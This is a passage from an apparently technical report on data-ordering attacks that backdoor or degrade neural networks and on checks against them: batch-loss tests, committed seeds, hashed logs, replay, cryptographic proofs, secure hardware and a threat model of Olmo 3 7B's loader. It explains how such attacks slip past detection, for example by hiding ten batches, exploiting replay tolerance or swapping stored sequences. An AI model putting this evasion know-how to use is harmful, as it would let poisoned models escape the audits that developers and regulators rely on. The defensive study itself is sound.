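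The method scores each class by how far the size of its change is from the median, in units of the typical spread, and flags any class that scores above 2. Suppose nine of a model's ten classes need changes of size 47, 48 and so on up to 55. If the tenth needs a change of only 20, it scores 8.2 and the method flags it. If a weaker backdoor reduces the change only to 44, the class scores 1.8 and passes.

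Jia and colleagues found that a malicious trainer can exploit this threshold without a new kind of trigger. They trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models using a lower learning rate for triggered images than for clean ones. When the rate for triggered images was a hundredth of the clean rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the models.

Since that attacker used triggered data, the experiment doesn't measure how well Neural Cleanse would detect a backdoor made from genuine batches. It might well miss one, because genuine batches only roughly imitate triggered ones and so may also leave a weak shortcut. Neural Cleanse also assumes a small trigger, but the most successful one in the data-ordering experiments covered the whole picture. TABOR, a related method, penalises large and scattered triggers, so it would be even less suited to that trigger. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy leaves no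 trigger for either method to reconstruct.

### What validation accuracy can catch

Validation accuracy is a better check against destructive attacks. Reshuffling produced an image classifier that did no better than guessing, which a team would notice. But the team might misdiagnose a subtler failure. In one of the reordering attacks by Shumailov and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model had a training loss of 0.02 and a test loss of 2.09, compared with 0.13 and 0.42 without an attack. That looks like ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data. An engineer would probably change the training settings rather than investigate the sampler.

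Small losses of accuracy are hard to attribute to a cause. Li and colleagues' order-only attack reduced their digit classifier's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a single run. If accuracy normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, a team would need about 16 clean runs and 16 suspect ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point drop. Li and colleagues also tested a poisoning attack that added 200 synthetic images to the 60,000 genuine ones. In most cases, it reduced accuracy from about 96 per cent to between 86 and 88. A drop that large is much easier to notice, and the synthetic images remain in the dataset for an investigator to find.

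Accuracy also needs a baseline. A team training a new kind of model may not know what score a clean run would have achieved.

### Testing the claim of stealth

Shumailov and colleagues call their attack "very stealthy" because it adds nothing to the data and two of its four variants use every example exactly once. They conclude that simple countermeasures are difficult. This is true of checks on the dataset, but less true if the defender has a reliable log of each batch's examples and loss.

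| Attack | How often each example appears | Contents of each batch | Batch losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch replacement | Repeats and omissions | Can look normal | Can look normal |
| Batch reshuffling by loss | Normal | Examples of similar difficulty | Much too varied |
| Batch reordering, replaying recorded batches | Normal | The same groups in every epoch | Normal, but in a suspicious sequence |
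| Batch reordering, with new batches each epoch | Normal | Normal | Normal, but in a suspicious sequence |

Counting how often each example appears exposes batch replacement. If the loader should use each example once per epoch, a single repeat shows that something is wrong. Storing an eight-byte fingerprint for each of 50,000 images takes only 400 kB per epoch. Counting is less decisive if the loader samples with replacement, because in a normal epoch about 37 per cent of the examples don't appear and 26 per cent appear more than once. The defender then has to look for examples that appear too often over many epochs.

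**Reshuffling.** Sorting examples by loss makes the batches differ from each other far more than they should. A useful measure is

$$F = \frac{B \times \text{variance of the batches' average losses}}{\text{variance of the individual losses}},$$

where *B* is the batch size. With random batches, *F* is close to 1. If the attacker sorts perfectly by the real model's loss, it is close to *B*. If the attacker uses a surrogate whose losses have a correlation of ρ with the real ones, *F* is about 1 + (*B* − 1)ρ². Even a poor surrogate with a correlation of 0.2 would raise *F* to about 2.2 for batches of 32. In an epoch of 1,563 batches, chance typically moves *F* by only about 0.04. The defender should score the examples with a fixed checkpoint, since losses also change as the model learns.

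The crudest version is easier still to catch. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, the probability that a random batch of 32 contains only one class is

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^{32} = 10^{-31}.$$

**Reordering.** This attack is the hardest to see because each batch looks normal on its own. The version that replays recorded batches has a weakness, though, because it groups the same examples together in every epoch. In one epoch of CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, about 775,000 pairs of images share a batch. Only about 480 of those pairs should share a batch again in the next epoch after a fresh shuffle, whereas all of them do in a replay.

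If the attacker forms new batches every epoch, only the order of the batches is abnormal. The defender can score the batches with a fixed checkpoint to find a rising or alternating pattern of losses, but has to know which pattern to look for. This version of the attack was also the least harmful.

### Ten batches in a long run

A backdoor attack can be too short to noticeably affect the averages on a training dashboard. Ten epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 contain about 15,600 batches, and the attacker may need to control only ten. If the losses on those ten are three standard deviations above the mean batch loss, they raise the average for the whole run by 0.002 standard deviations, whereas chance alone typically moves it by 0.008.

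Checking each batch separately isn't much better. An alarm set at three standard deviations would also go off for about 21 clean batches. If the ten attack batches are consecutive, averaging ten batches at a time would clearly expose them, but an attacker can spread them out.

The losses may not be unusual, since the published attack picks the best of 300 random batches by gradient, not by loss. Jia and colleagues argue that an update from reordered clean data would still fall outside the distribution of updates from random batches. That is doubtful for a single update, because an honest sampler would produce an equally close match about once every 300 batches. Ten such matches in a row would be very unlikely by chance, but the defender can't recognise them without knowing which gradient the attacker was trying to imitate. Repeated images are easier to look for, because an attacker who adds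 ten extra batches of 32 to an epoch makes 320 examples appear twice.

### Why an order can pass every test

Statistical tests can reject some suspicious batch orders, but there are too many possible orders for the tests to rule out an attack. An epoch of 1,563 batches can run in about 10⁴³¹⁵ orders. If a team applied 1,000 independent tests, each rejecting 1 per cent of random orders, more than 10⁴³¹⁰ orders would still pass all of them. An attacker who knows the tests can search among those for a harmful one.

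A good test of batch losses would block the published reshuffling attack, because an order whose losses look random can't also be sorted by loss. The test might not block an order based on another property, such as document source or gradient direction.

Stricter testing also causes more false alarms. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, run after each of 100 epochs, has a 63 per cent chance of going off at least once during a clean run.

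### Innocent reasons for a strange order

Curricula, caches and small shuffle buffers all depart from random order for legitimate reasons, and a test for randomness would flag them.

Bugs can have the same effect. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, searched GitHub for public code that shuffles a dataset and divides it into batches. About 10,800 files shuffled the examples first, as they should. Another 290, or 2.6 per cent, made the batches first and then shuffled the batches, so the examples within each batch stayed together. The search matched text patterns, so it doesn't show how many of these files were used to train a model or whether the data was already well mixed.

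This mistake can closely resemble an attack. If the loader makes its batches once and shuffles only their order every epoch, the same groups recur, as they do when an attacker replays recorded batches. If the files are also stored by class, as in the standard ImageNet layout, nearly every batch contains a single class. The probability of 10⁻³¹ therefore rules out a fair shuffle, but it doesn't show that anyone acted maliciously.

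Suppose that 2.6 per cent of training runs have this bug, one run in 10,000 is under attack, and a test always detects both. About one alarm in 260 would then be due to an attack. The attack rate is invented for illustration, but innocent causes will probably outnumber attacks in most organisations. A team should therefore investigate an alarm as a fault first, and preserve the evidence in case the cause is an attack. The team can avoid many false alarms by comparing the log with the order its own pipeline should have produced, instead of testing for randomness.

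Annamalai and colleagues also showed that an auditor can detect a faulty shuffle without seeing the sampler. They studied private training, which adds noise to the updates to hide whether any particular example was in the data. A number called ε limits how much the updates can reveal, and a smaller ε means better privacy. The auditor plants artificial gradients during training and measures how easily they can be detected in the noisy updates. In tests on small models with a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured ε was 0.09 with a full shuffle and 0.29 when the code shuffled only 1,000 of the 10,000 examples at a time. In a separate test, the measured ε reached 1.00 when the code made batches before shuffling.

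The auditor has to interfere with training and typically needs very many observations, up to a million in many of the experiments. The test detected batching before shuffling only when the auditor controlled every gradient. The test is therefore suitable for checking code before a real run, but malicious code that stayed inactive during the test would pass.

### Recovering the order from a finished model

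If nobody kept a reliable log of the order of the training data, the model may still contain traces of it. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether one model was derived from another.

The test takes a sample of training examples, measures the probability the model assigns to each one, and checks whether that probability tends to be higher for later examples. The correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1, which is too weak to date a single document but detectable over many. Reducing the probability of a chance result to one in 100 million takes about 300,000 examples when the correlation is 0.01 and about 30 million when it is 0.001.

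In one 7-billion-parameter model, traces of the first epoch's data order were still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens. The test also turned up an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. It lists the training dataset as the one with duplicates removed, but the traces of data order in the model strongly suggest that it was trained on the version with duplicates.

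An auditor could use the same method to check a developer's claim about the data order, but it has three important limits:

- The auditor needs a claimed order to test. The method can support or undermine that claim, but it can't reconstruct an unknown order from the model.
- It is insensitive to local changes. If an attacker rearranged the examples within each hundredth of the run, the claimed and actual positions would still have a correlation of 0.9999. The test would give almost the same result, and it would also miss ten altered batches among thousands.
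- The probabilities are valid only if the developer shuffled the data randomly. If the order ran from difficult text to easy text, even a model that had never seen the data would find the later examples more probable.

An auditor can use an unrelated model to score the difficulty of each example, then check whether the scores correlate with the examples' positions in the claimed order. A clear correlation would suggest that someone had sorted the data by difficulty.

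Kuditipudi and colleagues also compared models that had finished training on the same 50 billion tokens in different random orders. They could often tell which model had written 640 tokens of generated text, though the results varied widely. Training order therefore affects behaviour detectably, but an auditor would need to train comparison models to find the differences.

Another kind of trace appears in a model's internal values. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on six sets of facts, one after another. They replaced people's names in these facts with random strings so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining. A simple classifier using the model's internal values could tell names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy. After 30 more epochs of training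 on all six sets mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This could help an auditor find out whether a developer trained on one large body of text before another. To train the classifier, the auditor would need some examples whose position in training was already known. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on artificial datasets, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. When both stages covered the same people but used different questions, the classifier correctly identified a question's stage only about 60 per cent of the time, and further training on mixed data erased that signal.

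## Making the data order checkable

To check whether a model trained on its data in the planned order, a team has to fix that order before training and record what actually reaches the model. The team usually can't tell from a data order alone whether an attacker chose it.

### Comparing a log with a committed order

An honest trainer can run this check cheaply, in four steps:

1. Before training, hash every stored example and keep the hashes in a numbered list.
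2. Draw a long random seed and give a hash of it to someone outside the training team. The trainer can reveal the seed later but can't swap it for another.
3. During training, hash each example at the last point before the gradient update, and send the hashes to storage that the training team can't edit.
4. Recompute the order from the seed with a separate copy of the sampler, look up the expected hashes and compare them with the log.

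A hash hides the seed only if the seed is long. Anyone could hash all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds within minutes, find the one that matches, and learn the data order in advance.

Hashing the training data takes little computation. A trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 4 TB, which one processor core can hash in a little over an hour at 1 GB a second. With one 32-byte hash per sequence of 4,096 tokens, the log takes up about 8 GB. The comparison should treat each global batch as an unordered set, since the order within a batch hardly affects the update.

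This check needs no threshold, unlike a statistical test, because even one example in the wrong batch is a mismatch. Ten altered batches in a run of thousands would therefore show up. Restarts and machine failures also cause mismatches, so the team has to log those events separately to explain those mismatches.

Some pipelines need changes before their data order can be checked. If the workers crop photographs before the logging point, the hashes won't match the stored files. The team can either derive each crop from the seed and the example's number, so the checker can reproduce it, or move cropping after the logging point and trust the code that does it. A cache that serves whatever it holds, as Quiver's does, can't follow a committed order. A team that keeps such a cache can still check that each example appears once per epoch, but that check wouldn't catch reshuffling.

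Whether the comparison catches an attack depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attacker controls | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Storage, cache or prefetch queue, all before the logging point | Mismatch |
| The running sampler, but not the copy used for checking | Mismatch |
| The sampler code that both training and checking use | Can pass, because the code can give the checker the order it served |
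| The logging point | Can pass, because the attacker can log the expected hashes |
| Any code between the logging point and the update | Can pass, because the attacker can change the batch after the log records it |
| The choice of seed | Passes, although the attacker has picked the order from those the seeds allow |

The check therefore works only if the attacker does not control the reference sampler, the logging point or anything after it. A second implementation of the sampler, written by different people, is a modest precaution. Protecting the logging point is harder, because malicious code in any library the training program imports could reach it.

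### A seed that depends on the data

An outsider who doesn't trust the trainer can't rely on the trainer's log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol for this case. The trainer gives a verifier the dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier tests whether training on that data, in the required order, could have produced those checkpoints.

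The trainer may not choose the seed freely. It has to compute the seed from the dataset:

$$h_i = H(d_i), \qquad s = H(h_1, \ldots, h_N, s_{\text{rand}})$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_N$ are the examples, and *H* is a public hash function that joins multiple inputs end to end before hashing them. The trainer picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, to allow several experiments on the same data. Public generators then turn *s* into the starting weights and the data order.

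When a hash of the data determines the order, changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order. This stops a trainer from crafting an example that pushes the model in a chosen direction at a particular step. The trainer would need to know the parameters at that step, which depend on the order, which depends on the example. A trainer with only genuine data can't sort it by loss either, because the hash will almost never produce a sorted order.

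The trainer can still try all 2³² values of $s_{\text{rand}}$, about 4.3 billion, and keep the order it likes best. The best of that many random orders typically lies about 6.3 standard deviations from the average on whatever property the trainer measures. For the average loss of a first batch of 512, one standard deviation is 1/√512 of the spread between examples, so the trainer gains

$$\frac{6.3}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.28$$

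standard deviations, about a sixth of what an attacker gains by filling the batch from the hardest tenth of the data. The search is cheap, since the trainer needs to generate only the first 512 positions of each order. At the shuffling speed measured for PyTorch, that would take one core about six hours.

The search gives more control over a few chosen examples. A trainer could almost certainly find an order that puts nine chosen documents in the last tenth of the run, where the model is most likely to retain them. The trainer could also put one chosen ImageNet photograph first, but would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding an order that starts with two chosen photographs. The protection disappears with very small datasets, because 12 examples have 479 million possible orders and the trainer could get almost any of them.

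The 32-bit limit is also easy to evade. Adding a space to one document changes the dataset's hash and gives the trainer another 4.3 billion orders to try. The gain grows slowly, however. Even a billion billion attempts would raise the average loss of that first batch by only about 0.39 standard deviations. The verifier can remove the problem by supplying its own random number after the trainer has committed to the dataset, so that the trainer can't predict the order while it can still change the data.

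### Looking for the order in the checkpoints

A trainer could compute the required seed and then ignore it. To detect this, Choi and colleagues use models' tendency to overfit temporarily to the data they were just trained on. They define the memorisation score of an example *d* at a checkpoint *W* as the average loss on held-out examples minus the loss on *d*. They measure how much this score changes over each segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints.

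They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. They saw the same pattern in published models of up to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

The order test counts how many examples from the claimed segment have a larger increase than the median training example. If the claimed order is unrelated to the real one, about half should have a larger increase. Suppose 60 per cent do when the claim is true. In a sample of 1,000, the verifier would see about 600 instead of 500, more than six standard deviations above chance. But if a tenth of the examples had been in other segments, the count would be about 590, which is hard to tell from 600. The test can therefore confirm that the order is broadly right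 without ruling out a partial rearrangement.

A second test checks for omitted examples, so it is relevant to batch replacement. The verifier finds the cut-off that a tenth of held-out examples fall below. A much smaller share of the examples the model trained on should fall below it. Missing examples behave like held-out ones, so if 3 per cent of the claimed examples fall below the cut-off, at most about 30 per cent of them were missing. In experiments with 20 random seeds, this test separated complete segments from incomplete ones, including some that lacked only 5 per cent of their data.

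These tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run. The verifier computes four losses for every hundredth example, and each loss takes about a third as much computation as training on that example, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓. This figure doesn't include retraining the segments that look suspicious.

The order test can show only whether an example belongs to a segment, so the trainer must save at least two checkpoints per epoch. In the GPT-2 experiment, a segment held about 490 million tokens, and an attacker could have rearranged all of them within the segment without affecting the test. Memorisation also seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

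Undisclosed data is harder to find because the verifier can't measure memorisation of examples it doesn't have. The memorisation test failed when Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 per cent more data to one segment, or 5 per cent of computer code. But the parameters moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the difference. Small additions in a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect inserted backdoors. A trainer might also hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

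The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data as it trains. The complete dataset doesn't exist beforehand, so the trainer can't derive a seed from it. An honest trainer could still log the examples as they arrive, but would have no committed order to compare them with.

### Replay and its odds

To replay a segment of training, the verifier loads a checkpoint, reruns the segment with the claimed data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This tests whether the trainer reported the computation truthfully. A harmful data order will pass if the trainer reports it accurately, so the verifier also has to check that the order came from the committed seed.

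Repeating a segment of training exactly is difficult, even with fixed seeds. In *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues traced much of the variation between runs to parallel threads that share one random number generator. The number each thread receives depends on the order in which the threads call the generator. In one case, they used the same seed for two runs that trained an image classifier to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. Accuracy under attack was 28 per cent in one run and 48 per cent in the other, although both models scored about 87 per cent on ordinary images.

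Their tool, DETrain, gives each thread consistent random numbers and saves the other variables needed to resume training faithfully. If a shuffled dataset is too large to save, DETrain repeats only the shuffles up to the checkpoint and skips the gradient calculations. The team tested it on 29 training programs. To replay training from a checkpoint, a verifier needs the optimiser's state, the random number generators' states and the position in the data order, as well as the parameters.

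Different hardware adds rounding differences. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs may add the same gradients in different sequences, and the small differences grow over many steps. The verifier therefore has to accept approximate agreement. Choi and colleagues use the ratio

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\big)} < \varepsilon,$$

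where $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the reported checkpoints, $\hat W_i$ is the result of the replay and ε is the tolerance. If the segment moved the parameters by 10 units and the replay ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the ratio is about 0.02.

An attacker can exploit any tolerance the verifier allows. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that many small deviations could steer a model even if each one passes. Their verifier adds up the differences it finds and stops the run when the total exceeds a limit. It also repeats doubtful calculations at higher precision, which resolves many of the discrepancies that arise without tampering. Tolerance is a particular concern for batch reordering, which usually alters the parameters less than changing the batches' contents does. Shorter segments help because noise has less time to build up.

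Replaying everything would cost as much as the original training, so verifiers choose a sample. If a run has *n* segments, an attacker altered *a* of them and the verifier replays *r* at random, the chance of including at least one altered segment is

$$1 - \binom{n-a}{r}\bigg/\binom{n}{r}.$$

For a run of 100 segments, this gives:

| Altered segments | 5 replays | 13 replays | 50 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
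| 1 | 5% | 13% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 51% | 97% |
| 20 | 68% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, because detection also requires the replay to differ from the reported checkpoint by more than the tolerance. The trainer must commit to all the checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will pick.

Random replay is therefore a reasonable check on an attack that lasts for much of the run, as in the reshuffling experiments, but a poor one on a backdoor that needs only ten batches, because these could all fit in one segment. Choi and colleagues improve the chance of detection by first replaying segments with unusual parameter changes, jumps in validation loss or failed memorisation tests. A backdoor made from genuine batches might not produce any of these signs.

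An honest trainer can also use replay to find a hostile component, if it runs the replay through a different pipeline. A compromised prefetcher that supplies the data for both runs could repeat the attack and make the results match.

### Replicating training across providers

A client who outsources training may not have the hardware to replay it. Using the method of Jia and colleagues, the client can instead pay other providers to repeat some short stretches of the main provider's training. The client then compares how each pair of returned models behaves on test inputs and looks for a tight cluster of similar models, which should be the honestly trained ones. Finally, the client checks whether the main provider's model belongs to that cluster.

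In the detailed results, the reported success rate of 99.6 per cent is the share of correct verdicts on 240 servers, half of them malicious. The abstract describes it as the share of malicious providers identified, but the method caught all 120 malicious servers. Its one error was a false accusation against an honest server.

Those servers used eight image backdoors, and a smaller test with five servers added two text backdoors. None of these backdoors relied on the data order, so the method is untested against reordering. The honest servers used different random seeds, so the comparison has to tolerate ordinary differences in order. A client concerned about ordering attacks should instead give every provider the same committed order. Honest results would then differ mainly because of hardware noise, so the client could set a much tighter limit.

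Jia and colleagues also ran a test that relaxed their assumption that malicious providers don't collude. Three providers each ran the same job five times, and one malicious provider returned the same backdoored model every time. The client still caught it because two-thirds of the models came from honest providers. If colluding providers returned at least half of the models, many verdicts could be wrong.

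As with replay, the client can check only the sub-runs it repeats. If it sent five of the 45 sub-runs in the CIFAR-10 experiment to each of two extra providers, it would add 22 per cent to the training computation and have an 11 per cent chance of including the attacked sub-run, if only one was attacked. The behavioural comparison that worked best in the tests applies only to classifiers, so a client training a text generator would need another measure.

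### Cryptographic proofs of the order

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs in a system called ZKAudit. The trainer publishes a commitment to each example and sorts the commitments into a standard order. It then shuffles them using public random numbers that it can't influence, and proves that it carried out every SGD step correctly in the resulting order.

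If no trusted source of random numbers is available, the trainer can use a Merkle root. To compute it, the trainer hashes each committed example, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. The trainer then derives the random numbers for the shuffle from the root. This method has the same weakness as the seed of Choi and colleagues, because a trainer who dislikes the order can alter an example and try again. Using public random numbers released after the commitment avoids this.

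The proofs cover every step, so the verifier doesn't need to sample segments or allow for rounding noise. But they are slow to produce. For a MobileNet image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Even at the fastest rate, proving one epoch of ImageNet on the same machine would take nearly two years.

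Auditing is affordable for smaller tasks. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that an audit of a small film-recommendation model would cost $8,456, including proofs of two complete training runs. They warned that their protocol, ZKAudit, doesn't protect against poisoned data, since it proves only that the trainer used the committed examples correctly.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) chooses batches with a verifiable random function. The trainer uses a secret key and an input to compute a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The trainer can't choose the number for a given key and input, but it could try many keys or inputs until it gets a number it wants. To prevent this, the trainer has to register the key before it knows the data, and the protocol has to fix the inputs, for example as step numbers.

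The researchers wanted to stop trainers from faking the removal of someone's data. A dishonest trainer could search for permitted batches whose gradients resemble those of batches containing the deleted examples, much as the backdoor attacker searches for batches that imitate triggered ones. Random batches that the trainer can't choose make this search far less likely to succeed. The printed formula for picking an example has a small error. It takes the remainder after dividing by one less than the number of examples, so one example would never appear in training.

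Proving a step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds, but the neural network had only four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The reported times don't include the random function.

Proofs of complete training remain impractical for large language models in 2026. Ge and colleagues put the overhead at more than a thousand times the computation of ordinary training, even for some models with 10 million parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this overhead by proving how well a finished checkpoint performs on sequences from an auditor. The parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long it had been trained. Because the proof covers only the finished checkpoint's performance, it can't be used to check the data order.

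### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. If the sampler, the hash check and the log run inside such an environment on a rented machine, the cloud provider can't alter them with administrator access alone.

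An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. If a colleague has put a malicious sampler in the approved program, the hardware will still attest to it. Someone therefore has to review the loader and all its dependencies, and the attestation has to cover them. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that attests to the application as well as the virtual machine and GPU, which added only about 1 per cent to the attestation time.

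Protecting a whole training run now slows it moderately on the newest GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight B200 GPUs. They attribute it entirely to encrypting traffic between the GPUs. They tested a single host, so a large run spread over many machines might slow down more. They measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack, and they work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

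Older hardware is less suitable. NVIDIA's H100 can run in a protected mode, but it passes encrypted data through intermediate buffers, which slows training considerably. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that two language models generated 17.7 and 21.1 per cent fewer tokens per second in this mode, but it doesn't cover training. The earlier A100 and V100 have no protected mode.

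Physical access is a further problem when the trainer is the suspect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards secure hardware that runs fast but gives up resistance to physical attacks. A client renting from a large cloud company might accept that risk, but a regulator checking a company that owns its data centre has more reason to worry, because that company can open the machines.

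Teams with older GPUs can protect only the most sensitive parts. Ge and colleagues keep the random numbers, the model and the optimiser in a protected area of the CPU, while ordinary GPUs compute the gradients. The CPU recomputes randomly chosen steps and compares its results with the GPUs'. If a GPU used a different batch, its gradient would fail the comparison unless the difference fell within the tolerance. On language-model tasks, this added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time, whereas running everything on the protected CPU took eight to nine times as long.

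They built the system for private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. That training is already slow, so the relative overhead could be higher for ordinary training. Their limit on undetected cheating also needs rethinking for backdoors. They tolerate fewer than 50 altered steps because, in their tests, so few steps gave the trainer little or no gain in accuracy. An attacker planting a backdoor isn't seeking accuracy and may need only ten batches. If the CPU rechecks each step with probability *p*, the chance of checking at least one of *M* altered steps is

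$$1 - (1-p)^M.$$

Rechecking 5 per cent of steps would give a 92 per cent chance of checking at least one altered step if 50 were altered, but only a 40 per cent chance if ten were. To raise that 40 per cent to 95 per cent, the CPU would have to recheck about a quarter of the steps.

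## A threat model for one documented training run

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its Olmo language models. Olmo 3 7B, from 2025, is a better subject for a threat model than Ai2's newest release, a set of five small models that *Introducing Olmicro* announced on 30 November 2026. This is because a team at Google has since rebuilt Olmo 3 7B's data pipeline and trained the model again, so there are two accounts of how the text reached it. The threat model covers only the first and longest stage of pretraining. The later stages used other data, and each would need a separate threat model.

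### How the text reached the model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training for a single epoch on 5.93 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens and batches of about four million tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists first-stage checkpoints up to step 1,413,814. These figures agree if each batch held 512 sequences, for a total of 724 million sequences.

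Ai2 keeps the tokenised text in a public storage bucket, according to *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, MaxText's documentation for Google's version of the pipeline. The files are plain lists of four-byte token numbers, about 24 TB in total. The page does not cover where Ai2's own machines read the text from. In their account of the project's costs, Ettinger and colleagues mention a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs dedicated to Olmo 3 but do not name its operator.

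Ai2 trained the model with its own library, OLMo-core. *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows how the library orders the data. The loader numbers the sequences, shuffles the numbers using the seed plus the epoch number, and saves the result as an index file in a working directory. For this run the file would be 2.9 GB. Each batch is the next 512 entries, regardless of the number of GPUs, and PyTorch worker processes fetch the sequences. The published code may differ from the version Ai2 used to train Olmo 3, so an auditor would first have to identify that version.

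If an index file with the expected name already exists, the loader uses it without checking its contents. Each checkpoint records the seed, the epoch, the position in the order and a fingerprint of the dataset, but nothing that identifies the index file.

Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints. All but the last of the 21 first-stage checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* fall on multiples of 1,000 steps. This is consistent with a save every 1,000 steps, the interval Ai2 used when pretraining Olmicro, but doesn't prove it. At that interval, the run would have 1,414 segments.

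### The threat model

In the table, "unstated" means that the loader's code, MaxText's documentation and the cost account in *Olmo 3* all leave the point open.

| Component | Principal | Access | Knowledge | Feasible attack | Existing check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token files | Storage operator (unstated) | Returns the bytes of each sequence | All the text, no model | Swap genuine sequences between positions | Dataset fingerprint, compared when training resumes | The loader doesn't hash each sequence |
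| Training machines | Cluster operator (unstated) | Everything that runs on them | The live model and the text | Any | Unstated | No check on the same machines is independent |
| Seed and settings | Anyone who can edit the run's configuration | Seed, and whether to shuffle | Public code | Choose among seeds, or turn shuffling off | Each checkpoint records the seed | Whether anyone committed to the seed beforehand is unstated |
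| Index file | Anyone who can write to the working directory | The order of the whole run | The planned order | Substitute another order, with or without repeats | The loader checks that the file exists | Nothing verifies its contents |
| Loader code | Ai2 engineers and outside contributors to OLMo-core | Order and selection | The live model, if the code shares its process | Adapt the order to the model's losses | Anyone can read the code; who reviews changes is unstated | No log outside the engineers' control is described |
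| Workers and prefetch queue | PyTorch maintainers and Ai2 engineers | Sequences on their way to the model | Text, usually no model | Substitute other sequences | Each batch must have the right number of tokens | Nothing verifies which tokens they are |
| Repetition filter | Ai2 engineers | Which sequences count towards the loss | Text | Cancel the effect of chosen sequences | Unstated | The sequences still arrive, so a delivery log looks normal |
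| Checkpoint store | Operator (unstated) | Seed and position when training resumes | Past states of the model | Change the seed partway through | The loader prints a warning | Training continues with the new seed |

The repetition filter sets the loss to zero on any sequence in which a phrase of up to 13 tokens occurs at least 32 times, so that the model doesn't learn from junk text. An attacker who changed this rule could keep chosen sequences from affecting the update, even though they would still reach the GPU and appear in every log. A log of delivered sequences therefore needs to include the filter's decisions.

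The checkpoint row comes from a feature meant to keep the order consistent. When the seed in a checkpoint differs from the one in the settings, the loader uses the checkpoint's seed. If an attacker changed that seed halfway through the epoch, the second half would follow a different shuffle, and about a quarter of the sequences would appear twice and another quarter not at all. This would probably do little harm, since the new order is still random, but anyone who later recomputed the order from the original settings would get the wrong result.

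### A storage operator who cannot see the model

Suppose the storage operator controls the token files but not the checkpoints. The loader requests sequences by number, so the operator can't change the order of the requests but can change which text each one returns. Every sequence occupies exactly 32,768 bytes, and OLMo-core assigns each file a known range of sequence numbers. The operator can therefore swap two sequences, returning B when the loader requests A and vice versa. File sizes stay the same, every sequence is genuine, and each still appears once.

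To use this, the operator has to know when the loader will request each sequence. The loader's default seed is 0. If Ai2 chose another small number, the operator could test candidates against the first few requests. At the shuffling speed measured for PyTorch, one processor core could try 10,000 seeds in about 20 hours.

The operator also needs a surrogate to rank the text by difficulty. Ai2 had already published good candidates in the Olmo 2 models, since Olmo 3 uses the same tokeniser and closely follows their design. Scoring all the text with a one-billion-parameter surrogate would take one GPU about 340 days, or a hundred GPUs half a week. Delivering the attack is therefore feasible, but its effect on single-epoch pretraining remains untested.

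The existing checks would probably miss the swap:

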